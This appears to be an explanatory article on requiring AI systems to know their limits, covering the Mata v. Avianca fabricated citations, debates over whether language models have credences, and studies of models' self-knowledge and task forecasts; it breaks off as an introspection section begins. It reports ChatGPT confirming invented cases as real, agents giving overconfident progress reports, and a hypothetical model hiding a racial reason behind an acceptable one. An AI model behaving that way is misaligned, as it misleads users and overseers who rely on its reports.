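# Self-knowledge, calibration and belief updating as requirements for AI systems

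## What it means to require an AI system to know its limits

An AI system that knows its limits can tell what it knows, has confidence that matches how often it is right, and changes its answers when the evidence changes. These properties are called self-knowledge, calibration and belief updating. Regulators, standards bodies and AI developers increasingly ask for them, especially in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. People have long expected the same of doctors and expert witnesses, but it is harder to write as a requirement for a machine, partly because philosophers disagree on whether language models have beliefs, and partly because a company can formally comply with a vague requirement while changing little.

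### A court filing with invented cases

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. This was a point of federal law outside his usual practice, and he asked ChatGPT about it, believing it was "like a super search engine". ChatGPT gave him cases with courts, dates and docket numbers. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed a brief citing these cases without reading any of them and filed it in March 2023.

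The June 2023 ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Judge Castel sanctioned two lawyers and their firm, lists six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The citation for the most prominent, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, leads to an unrelated case from a different court. Schwartz, one of the lawyers, had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and whether the other cases were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and available in Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. The lawyers and the firm jointly had to pay $5,000 and write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

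Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already imposed a duty that would have caught this. Anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal claims have a basis in law. A few minutes in a law library would have been enough. Schwartz did look for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and relied on it anyway, supposing that it was unpublished or hard to access.

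The duty on the person who files has not stopped the problem. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or at least implied that a party had relied on material invented by an AI system (a "hallucination"). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put its total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, some 90% of them from that year. Charlotin had 1,398 by early May 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a vendor's blog, gives 2,184 for 10 October. Part of that growth must come from more people using these tools and from judges looking harder, so the count is a poor measure of how often the systems err, but it does show that many errors still reach judges under a rule addressed to users. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), says most of the American cases come from people without a lawyer.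 Rule 11 binds them too, but they are the least able to pay for a database to check citations.

The fame of the Mata case does not seem to deter everyone. In February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla of the same New York court entered default judgment against a company whose lawyer had cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. In his defense, the lawyer contrasted his conduct with that in Mata and attributed to that ruling a quotation that does not appear in it. He testified that he had run his brief through three rounds of AI review, but Failla found his account incoherent, so the episode is weak evidence on whether one AI tool can check another. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) adds that in October she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to another defendant's attorney, who had reported the errors. Courts have also tried stating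 the duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule change this year under which filings must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

All of these duties fall on people. A duty could instead apply to the system, or to the company that supplies it. To understand what that duty could require, we need to know roughly what happened when Schwartz typed his question.

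### From token probabilities to stated confidence

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*, where *z* is the score. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Many current systems also run searches or write pages of working before they answer, but they produce that text in the same way.

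A language model's token probabilities directly measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, though they are sometimes a useful measure of confidence too. Once a model has written "925 F.3d", the abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number is almost certain to follow, whether or not the case exists. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.35, so a long true answer can score lower than a short false one. The probability of a claim is also divided among its different wordings, such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra".

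Stated confidence is the probability or the wording of certainty that appears in the output. When a chatbot writes "I am 90% sure", the "90" is itself a token, which the model might have produced with a probability of 0.4 while "95" had 0.3. The way the model generates text does not guarantee that the stated figure matches the probability of the answer, or that either matches how often such answers are right. ChatGPT gave Schwartz no figure, but it told him that *Varghese* "does indeed exist", which a reader would take as certainty.

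A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7 would think 70 pence a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains. Credences differ from token probabilities, which apply to strings of text rather than to claims about the world. Researchers disagree about whether a language model has any credences and where in the model one would look for them.

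### Being right, and knowing when one is right

Requiring suppliers to make their systems accurate would help, but probably not enough. In a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library cites, legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of queries. Those figures describe older versions of the tools, but the tools that Charlotin lists for decisions of April 2026 include LexisNexis and CoCounsel, both products for professionals. As long as some answers are wrong, users need to know which ones.

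Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, describe this need by borrowing epistemology's distinction between first-order competence, which is being right, and second-order competence, which is recognising the limits of one's own reliability. They argue that a system can have either competence without the other, since an accurate system may overstate its certainty and an inaccurate one may properly mark its inventions as unverified.

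Suppose system A answers 100 legal questions, gets 90 right, and presents every answer as settled. System B gets only 60 right but attaches warnings to 45 answers, including 38 of its 40 mistakes. A lawyer who relies on every answer without a warning will accept ten errors from A and two from B. With B, the lawyer also has to look up the 45 flagged answers, seven of which were correct. Despite its poor accuracy, B is the better tool when answers are easy to check and a mistake would be disastrous, while A is preferable for casual questions.

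There is some evidence of this gap in practice. Karnatak and colleagues cite MetaMedQA, a 2025 medical benchmark that tests whether models notice when the correct answer is missing from the options. Models with high accuracy on ordinary medical questions did not always have this ability.

They also find two failures of the system in the Mata case. ChatGPT presented invented authorities with no warning, and later confirmed them when the user asked directly. They seem right that a test confined to first answers would miss the second failure. It is less clear that this failure contributed to what went wrong in the lawsuit, because Schwartz gave the court two accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that ChatGPT's assurance had misled him before he submitted the cases. In his second, he said that he asked in May 2023, after the court had ordered the lawyers to explain themselves,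 and that the assurance only confirmed his suspicions. If the second account is true, the false confirmation came too late to do any harm. A warning in the first answer might not have saved him either, since he disregarded his own failed search and a brief from Avianca stating that most of the cases could not be found.

### Four properties that can come apart

"Knowing one's limits" often serves as a loose name for several things, and a requirement has to keep them separate.

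- Knowing limits, in the narrow sense, means that a system can tell which questions and tasks it handles reliably and which lie beyond its knowledge or abilities.
- Calibration means that confidence agrees with frequency, so that 80% of the answers a system gives at 80% are right.
- Sound reasoning means that a system's conclusions follow from the grounds it gives, and that those grounds are the ones that really led to the answer.
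- Updating means that a system changes its answers, or its confidence in them, when new evidence calls for it and by as much as the evidence warrants.

In *Computer Says*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest that well-calibrated probabilities may be all the humility a doctor needs from a machine when a diagnosis rests on plentiful biomedical data. But a choice of treatment may also depend on what the patient has lived through and can tolerate, about which the system has no data. There they want it to signal a "scope boundary", a notice that something relevant is missing. A system could be calibrated and still fail to do this. For example, it could give a treatment a 70% chance of success, be right about that across thousands of patients, and then recommend the treatment to someone who would find the side effects unbearable, without indicating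 that it lacked that information. Improving the 70% estimate would not fix this, because the estimate does not cover what the patient can tolerate.

An AI system can also fail only at updating. A chatbot might give the right dose of a drug with a reasonable 85% confidence, then drop to 20% because the user wrote "are you sure?", which is not evidence about the dose. A test that scored only the first reply would miss this failure.

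Both groups of writers judge the system by what it does. Starke and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot have knowledge or self-awareness, but that one can still assess humility from observable behaviour. Karnatak and colleagues ask only whether outputs function as if the system had the relevant property. This helps regulators because an auditor can test behaviour without first settling a question in the philosophy of mind. The test is still not easy to write, and Karnatak and colleagues acknowledge that they offer principles without a scoring rubric or validated instrument.

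### The five parts of a requirement

"The system shall communicate its limits" is an aspiration until it specifies who must meet it, for which uses, by what measure, at what threshold and on what proof. It is then a requirement, in the sense that someone could establish a breach. Rule 11 specifies all five, some of them loosely. The right-hand column below sketches a counterpart for a legal research tool, with illustrative percentages.

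| Part | Rule 11 | A possible duty on a research tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who | The lawyer or unrepresented party who presents the paper | The company that supplies the tool |
| Which uses | Papers presented to a US federal court | Answers to legal questions that cite authorities |
| What measure | The inquiry that came before the filing | The share of non-existent cases that carry a warning, in the first answer and again when the user asks if the case is real; the share of genuine cases that carry one |
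| What threshold | "Reasonable under the circumstances" | At least 95% of the non-existent cases; at most 5% of the genuine ones |
| What proof | A signature and, if the court has doubts, a hearing | An outside auditor's test on questions new to the company, which the auditor repeats for each version |

The measure has two halves because, if the duty covered only invented cases, the company could meet it by printing "this may be inaccurate" under every answer, and the reader would learn nothing from the warning. Karnatak and colleagues explicitly do not count generic disclaimers as humility, and Starke and colleagues warn that excessive caution where the evidence is very strong can mislead as badly as overconfidence.

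The two columns differ most in their thresholds. Rule 11 can leave "reasonable" open because a judge applies it afterwards to a single filing and can question the lawyer. A company releasing a tool to a million users has to know beforehand what will count as enough. A duty on systems therefore tends to require numerical thresholds, and their usefulness depends on the quality of the underlying measure.

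### Who writes such requirements

Requirements that an AI system know its limits appear in several kinds of text, which differ in how binding they are. Laws, such as the European Union's AI Act, bind everyone within their scope, and regulators or courts can penalise breaches. Technical standards, issued by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), set out detailed methods and criteria, and following them is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Voluntary frameworks offer principles and good practice, such as the "Knowledge Limits" principle of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which organisations may adopt as far as they like.

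Developers' behaviour specifications are the newest of the four kinds, and they influence a model's outputs most directly. In documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a company describes how its models should behave, including how they should express doubt, and uses the description to train them. But the company can also rewrite its specification, and unless it invites outside review, it alone judges whether its models comply.

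## Whether an AI system can have beliefs and degrees of confidence

A rule that asks an AI system to state how sure it is seems to presuppose that the system has some degree of confidence to report. When a chatbot prints "I am 90% sure", it is an open question whether the figure measures anything that exists independently of the statement.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) argues that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences, or degrees of confidence, to language models. It concludes that the models plausibly have credences, though this is unproven, and that the usual measurements may well miss them.

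### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Researchers sometimes write that a model is, for example, 75% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Keeling and Street reject two readings of such statements as shorthand. On the first, the statement refers to a token probability, but researchers describe models as confident about geography, logic and film directors, not only about the next word. On the second, it refers to a number that engineers have found a way to extract, which is useful because it matches how often the model is right but implies nothing about the model's opinions. Keeling and Street reject this reading because researchers often give honesty as their aim. They quote a 2022 warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person, which only makes sense if imitating confidence differs from having it.

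This shows what some researchers intend, but the quotations come from work that is largely about honesty. An engineer who wants a legal research tool to flag answers that may be wrong can consistently adopt the second reading. A weather service does the same when it publishes a 70% chance of rain without claiming that its software believes anything about the rain. Keeling and Street allow for exceptions of this kind. These exceptions matter a good deal to regulators, who can define "confidence" in a rule without following researchers' usage.

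### Evidence for credences inside a model

One tradition, common in economics, treats credences, or degrees of confidence, as a mathematical summary of someone's choices. Keeling and Street use the other main account, on which a credence is a real mental state that combines with desires to cause behaviour. A computer can have a credence in this sense only if the same mental state can exist in different materials. Functionalism allows this because it defines a mental state by its causes and effects rather than its material.

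A model's own reports are poor evidence that it has beliefs or degrees of confidence. Its training text is full of people reporting how sure they are, so it would produce similar sentences whether or not it had such states. A more promising approach is to look for the best explanation of what models can do. If a model finds its way around a simulated space using text commands and then describes the layout correctly, perhaps it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But patterns in language might also explain its performance.

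Researchers have therefore looked inside the networks. They train small separate programs, called probes, to use a network's internal activity to predict facts about the text it is processing, such as whether a sentence is true. Probes do this better than chance. Keeling and Street point out that the activity need not be a belief, because a probe could also succeed by detecting desires that happened to line up with the truth. Even if it is a belief, it might be all-or-nothing, with no degree of confidence.

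This verdict now looks slightly too cautious about degrees of confidence. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers (the network design behind language models) on sequences from an artificial process with hidden states. The networks' internal activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. This is close to a credence, but the experiment used a toy process and doesn't show that a chatbot has credences about a real place such as Canberra.

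### Why the usual measurements may miss

Researchers try to measure a model's credences, if it has any, in three ways: they ask it to state its confidence as a number, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or read the probabilities it assigns to tokens such as "Yes". Keeling and Street find problems with each method.

When a model states its confidence, the figure is sampled from several it could have printed, so a single report may miss the model's credence by chance. Asking the question repeatedly and counting the answers deals with that, but the result then depends on settings that the user or developer chooses. The main setting is temperature, a number *T* that divides every token's score before the softmax. In the earlier example with scores of 5, 3 and 1, the top token's probability is 0.87 at *T* = 1, 0.98 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.67 at *T* = 2, so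 someone counting answers would report a different confidence for the same network at each temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the whole vocabulary. Even then, they see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should equal the model's credence in it.

A different difficulty is how to translate token probabilities into a credence. Suppose a model is asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to other affirmatives such as "Sure", 0.20 to all forms of "No", 0.12 to "Probably", and 0.08 to irrelevant words.

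- Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.50, which arbitrarily ignores "Sure".
- Adding all the affirmatives gives 0.60, but then the credences for and against do not sum to 1, because some probability went to irrelevant words.
- Dividing the affirmatives by the affirmatives and denials together gives 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This leaves out "Probably", which is a perfectly good answer, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of printing "Probably" with a 50% chance of printing "Yes".

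Rewording the question as "Is it true that Canberra is the capital?" can change all of these numbers.

Scientists often trust an instrument before they understand it, and agreement among the three methods would give each some support. That support would be weaker than it seems, however, because the methods are not independent. The same network, prompt and settings produce all three results and can distort them together.

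### Four criteria for a belief

An economist can learn how confident a person is in a claim by offering bets, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not want them. They add that language models offer little other behaviour to observe. That is truer of the chatbots of 2024 than of today's agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. But researchers can inspect and edit every number inside a network, which they cannot do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that marks sentences such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that helps to determine the output. They propose four criteria for calling such a state a belief, each of which a state can satisfy to a greater or lesser degree.

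**Accuracy.** The state should mark this sentence as true and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, and it should also correctly mark sentences about many other settled facts that the model ought to have learned in training. Researchers can only test accuracy on settled facts, and the true sentences about those are mostly also easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. An accurate probe may therefore be detecting one of those properties instead of truth.

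**Coherence.** If the state marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it should also mark "Australia's capital is Canberra" as true and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" as false. It should also work for compounds such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Paris is in France". When Levinstein and Herrmann tested a published probing method on negated sentences in earlier work, its accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

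**Uniformity** means that a method of reading a model's internal state that works for capitals should also work for drug doses and court cases. An auditor would care about this most, since the point of reading a model's beliefs is to do it where nobody knows the answer. The evidence so far is mildly discouraging. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the pattern separating true statements from false ones could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein think better tools may yet find a more complicated pattern that holds across subjects.

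**Use.** The state should affect what the model does. A researcher could switch the marker for the Canberra sentence from true to false, then ask the model where to visit Australia's Parliament. If it names another city, it was relying on the marker. Marks and Tegmark tried a simpler version, altering the model's internal activity and observing how it answered true-or-false questions. There is no general test, because nobody knows in enough detail how a model uses what it represents.

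None of the probing methods that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss clearly satisfies all four criteria. A method that did might have shown whether ChatGPT internally represented the invented case *Varghese* as genuine when it told Steven Schwartz that the case was real. If ChatGPT did not represent it as genuine, the assurance was closer to a lie than to a mistake. The criteria apply to a model at one moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether having beliefs also requires changing them sensibly as evidence comes in.

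### The sceptics

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) deny that language models hold beliefs. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which the program repeatedly picks a likely next step. In their account, the conclusion of an answer is where the walk stops, and true and false continuations differ only in how likely they are.

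They then compare human judgement with a model's output at seven stages and find a "fault line" at each. People start from perception and a shared social world and parse situations, while a model starts from text and splits it into tokens. People also draw on remembered experience, have motives, reason about causes, monitor their own uncertainty, and make judgements that express their values and have consequences for them. The authors argue that a model has statistical associations between words in place of all this.

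The fault line most relevant to self-knowledge is metacognition, the monitoring of uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that models lack it entirely, so that "I'm not sure" is just another likely phrase. They also claim that a person can withhold judgement while a model must always produce an output. But a model can output "I don't know" without committing itself to an answer. Whether that phrase reflects anything inside the model is an empirical question, which researchers have begun to test with experiments on introspection.

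An older argument holds that a model's outputs have no meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein associate it with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, among others. On this view, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate something and because the words connect to things in the world. A system trained only on text has neither. When it prints "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the reader supplies the meaning, and the system expresses no belief. Some philosophers answer that words refer partly through their history of use in a community, which is how a person who has never been to Australia can talk about Canberra.

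Goldstein and Levinstein consider three sceptical challenges and conclude that all of them fail: that models have no contact with the world, that they are only trained to predict words, and that they rely on memorised text and shallow shortcuts. Their strongest example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Using probes, the researchers could read from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited this internal record of the board, the network's predicted moves changed to match the edited position. This worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, which the network could hardly have memorised.

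Other experiments in their survey concern language models' lack of contact with the world. Models trained only on text arrange colour words in a structure that partly mirrors how similar the colours look to people, and probes can recover the rough locations of cities from the activity of the Llama-2 models. Herrmann and Levinstein reject the claim that a word predictor cannot track the truth, because they think it confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, and they came to track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce.

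These replies make it hard to maintain that models represent only which words go together, but they do not establish that models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, and that part of Othello-GPT's skill seems to come from a collection of rough rules. More importantly, almost every theory ties belief to a disposition to act in pursuit of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of such a disposition.

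The practical advice in the fault-lines paper would be sensible whether or not models have beliefs, just as hospitals want second opinions on doctors' judgements even though doctors have beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want regulation to shift from what systems output to where those outputs enter human judgement. Rules would separate uses in which a model assists from uses in which its answer effectively becomes the decision, and would require human review with clear accountability when the stakes are high. Suppliers would disclose whether an answer rests on evidence or conjecture.

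Such rules are unlikely to be enough by themselves, though. Rule 11 already applies when someone files a chatbot's answer in an American court, yet filings still cite invented cases. The paper also recommends testing whether a system expresses uncertainty, asks for missing information and declines to answer when it should, which evaluators can do even if the system has no beliefs.

### Goldstein's argument against ideal rationality

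Another paper by Goldstein, *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, gives the sceptics some support. It argues that the probabilities a model states in its text will break the laws of probability even if its token probabilities are "semantically coherent", meaning that they reflect a consistent view of the claims that the words express. For instance, the chance of "yes" to a question equals the chance of "no" to its negation.

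His example involves two outcomes that cannot both happen, such as a home win and a draw in a football match. The model divides its weight among three hypotheses about how likely the outcomes are.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Home win | Draw | Home win or draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is consistent, since the last figure is the sum of the two before it. Suppose someone asks about each outcome in a separate conversation, and the program always prints the most likely answer. It prints 30% for a home win and 40% for a draw, because hypothesis 1 has the most weight. These add up to 70%, but for "home win or draw" it prints 30%, because hypotheses 2 and 3 both give that figure and together have a weight of 0.6.

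A bookmaker could exploit this with tickets that pay $100. At its own prices, the model buys a ticket on the home win for $30 and one on the draw for $40, and sells a ticket on "home win or draw" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If either of its tickets wins, it collects $100 but owes $100 on the ticket it sold. If the away side wins, no ticket pays, so the model loses $40 whatever the result. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Goldstein constructs a similar case for preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 0.6, and would pay a little for each swap in a cycle that returns it to the option it started with. Sampling answers at random makes the inconsistency worse, because the model may then give contradictory answers to the same question.

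A person with the same uncertainty would take a weighted average of the hypotheses, which gives 21% for a home win, 25% for a draw and 46%, the sum of the two, for either. Goldstein thinks the problem is that a word predictor prints a likely answer, which is a different task from calculating an average.

His argument does not support the "never" in his title. He concedes that a model can avoid the problem within one conversation, where it can see that it has already answered 30% and 40%. The example also depends on asking the model each question only once. A supplier could remove the incoherence by asking each question many times and displaying the mean answer. With the weights in the table, the means would be about 21%, 25% and 46%, the same as the careful person's answers. In this example, at least, the incoherence comes from how people use the model.

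Goldstein also claims that even coherent probabilities inside the network would not be beliefs, because they do not combine with desires to produce coherent action. That may be right about belief, but it makes no difference to someone who needs a tool's warnings to coincide with its mistakes.

Regulators do not demand ideal rationality of people and need not demand it of AI systems. Goldstein notes that human preferences may be circular and that most theories of belief require only a reasonable degree of coherence. He suggests measuring how often models are incoherent and comparing the rate with that of humans. Suppose a doctor asks a model about two rival diagnoses separately and gets 30% and 40%, then gets 30% for "one or the other". The doctor would have good reason to complain. A rule could limit the size or frequency of such gaps, which researchers have started to measure, without requiring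 that there be none.

### What a requirement has to assume

Someone who takes an instrumental stance can set aside the question of whether an AI system has beliefs. They use "the system is 80% confident" to summarise how its outputs behave: about 80% of such answers are right, and the stated confidence is lower for harder questions and changes when relevant evidence arrives. Functionalism, by contrast, is a theory of what beliefs are. A functionalist who found a state with the right causes and effects would conclude that the model really does believe something, whereas the instrumental stance neither supports nor requires that conclusion.

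Keeling and Street reject a reading close to this one as an account of what researchers mean, but they accept that it is enough for some purposes. In their view, if the aim is to get calibrated estimates, it does not matter whether the estimates reflect underlying credences. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly allow that people can sometimes trust a system without looking inside it, if its uncertainty estimates are robust and reliable. Karnatak and colleagues take the same approach to humility.

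The stance has two weaknesses. A model that has learned to imitate a calibrated person on familiar questions may fail on unfamiliar ones, and a test of familiar questions would not reveal this. Some duties are also inherently about what happens inside the system. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job candidates, rejects one because of race, and prints an acceptable reason. Each printed explanation could look fine, but a rule that the system must give its real reasons is partly about what caused the decision.

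Duties about stated confidence require only modest assumptions. An auditor must be able to check the answers to some questions, and the system must behave consistently enough for a test to predict how it will behave in use. The duties also have to apply to the product as people use it, including its temperature and standing instructions, because testing the same network at other settings could give quite different results. They don't depend on whether the network contains credences, whether any internal state meets the four criteria, or whether the outputs would meet a decision theorist's standards.

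A requirement can be worded to avoid assuming that the system has beliefs, as in "Of the answers shown at 80%, at least 75% shall be right." "The system shall report its true confidence" assumes that a true confidence exists and that an auditor has some way to find it. A ban on asserting what the system believes to be false has the same problem. With present methods, an auditor could show that ChatGPT's assurance about *Varghese* was false and came without a warning, but not that ChatGPT believed it to be false.

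## Knowing what it knows, what it can do and what goes on inside it

A requirement about the confidence an AI system states can avoid the question of whether the system has beliefs. Self-knowledge is harder to treat this way because it covers three abilities: knowing what the system knows, what it can do and what goes on inside it. The third is by definition about the system's internals.

- Factual self-knowledge is the ability to tell whether one has a particular fact, such as what a court decided in a case.
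- Task forecasting is the ability to predict whether one will succeed at a job, such as repairing a fault in a program.
- Introspection is the ability to report one's own internal states, using evidence that an outside observer does not have.

These abilities need different tests. Researchers can check a model's claim to know a fact against the correct answer, and its forecast of how it will do on a task against the result. To check its report of an internal state, they have to know what the state was, and the surest way is to induce it themselves. Language models are moderately good at judging which facts they know, but overconfident about which tasks they can do. The evidence on introspection is mixed, but most requirements don't depend on it.

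### Whether it has a fact

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models at Anthropic to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They put each trivia question to a model 30 times. If it gave 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then gave the model an extra output, trained to predict the label from the question alone. This output is called P(IK), the probability that "I know".

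They measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On new trivia questions their largest model reached 0.86. Without further training it reached 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing short programs, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. When they also trained it on passages, arithmetic and programs, the figure for passages rose to 0.85. Factual self-knowledge in one subject is therefore weak evidence of the same ability in another. P(IK) did rise appropriately when the prompt included a document that helped answer the question, which is encouraging for research tools that retrieve documents first.

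Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their interpretation, which is that the model might have learned to judge how hard a question is in general rather than whether it can answer it. For example, it could give "What is the capital of France?" a high score and a question about an obscure footballer's birthplace a low one only because it has learned that most people and most models find the second question harder.

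Psychologists have the same problem with people, who often report low confidence in questions that look difficult, whatever they know. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, borrow a measure from research on human metacognition. They ask a model a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, ask whether it knows the answer. *H* is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claimed to know, and *F* is the share of wrongly answered ones that it claimed to know. The measure is

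*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the curve below it. A value of 0 means that the claims carry no information, 1 is moderate, and 2.5 or more is close to perfect.

The table gives their results for three commercial models and for one small open model before and after special training. The *H* and *F* columns are derived from their published percentages.

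| Model | Answers right | *H* | *F* | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

Gemini 3 Flash claimed to know 97.0% of the questions it got right and 88.4% of those it got wrong. *z*(0.970) is about 1.88 and *z*(0.884) is about 1.20, a difference of 0.68. Its claims matched its results on 91% of questions, the highest rate of any model in the study, but a program with the same accuracy that claimed to know every answer would have scored 93%.

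Park and colleagues improved the Qwen model by making copies of the network with small random changes, scoring every copy, shifting the network towards the copies that did well, and repeating the process. A copy earns one point for a right answer, and another for saying it knew the answer when it was right or didn't know when it was wrong. Without the point for right answers, a copy could get full marks by answering everything wrongly and always saying it didn't know.

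The improvement held for other languages and for invented facts that the researchers had taught the model. The invented facts matter because a general sense of which questions are hard would help little with them. The model might still rely on familiarity, though, as people do. Its accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, so the training changed more than its self-knowledge.

A model with a high *d*′ can still be unsafe to rely on. After training, the Qwen model had the highest *d*′ in the table, yet it gave wrong answers to 30% of the questions it claimed to know, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *d*′ is a good measure of whether a model's claims are informative, but a regulator who wants to protect users would also need to limit the number of errors a model makes without warning the user.

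### Whether it will succeed at a task

An AI agent that attempts a job beyond its abilities may waste hours or do damage before anyone notices. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) ran three experiments on models' forecasts of their own success. All three used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the first two also used models from Meta.

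The first used 1,140 short programming tasks. Before attempting each task, each model estimated its probability of solving it in one try. Every model overestimated its success rate. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but newer and larger models were not generally better at this. Only Anthropic's Claude models became less overconfident as their general abilities rose.

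The second experiment tested how the forecasts affected decisions. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. It could decline, or accept and gain $1 for a correct program or lose $1 for an incorrect one. If the chance of success is *p*, accepting earns an average of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, dollars, so a model maximizing its average earnings should accept when *p* is above one half. Barkan and colleagues arranged the contracts so that half were within the model's abilities. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

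They repeated this 512 times per model. Each model accepted contracts above a fairly consistent level of confidence, so its choices were close to rational given its own forecasts, but those forecasts were too high. A model that puts its chances at 80% expects to make 60 cents, but if the real chance is 50%, it makes nothing on average. Experience helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profits rose, mostly because it took fewer risks and hardly at all because it got better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 changed very little and roughly broke even. After eight contracts, half of them beyond its abilities, every model still forecast a success rate above 50%.

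This experiment tests a useful skill, but a model needs little self-knowledge to do well on it. Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all their original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Someone who knew only which tasks are hard for language models in general could have made the full profit.

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 realistic software repairs, with up to 70 tool uses for each. After every tool use, the model forecast whether it would eventually succeed. The instructions said that the accuracy of these forecasts was what mattered. As the work progressed, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average. Their confidence first rose quickly on repairs they went on to complete, then rose slowly on those they failed. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten at the repairs, became much less overconfident. Only four of the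 ten models had significantly better discrimination after finishing the work than after the first step. Models that write out their reasoning before acting did no better than the others.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, have since had several successors, and the improvement across Claude models in the first experiment suggests that current models could do better. Barkan and colleagues also had to switch off written reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before forecasting. The third experiment does not have this limitation and is closest to how people use agents. It gives a fairly strong reason not to treat an agent's progress reports as evidence that the job is going well.

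### What goes on inside it

A chatbot's account of its inner workings is no better evidence than its statements about its beliefs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem with an experiment he calls concept injection, in which he plants a known state inside the network and checks whether the model reports it.

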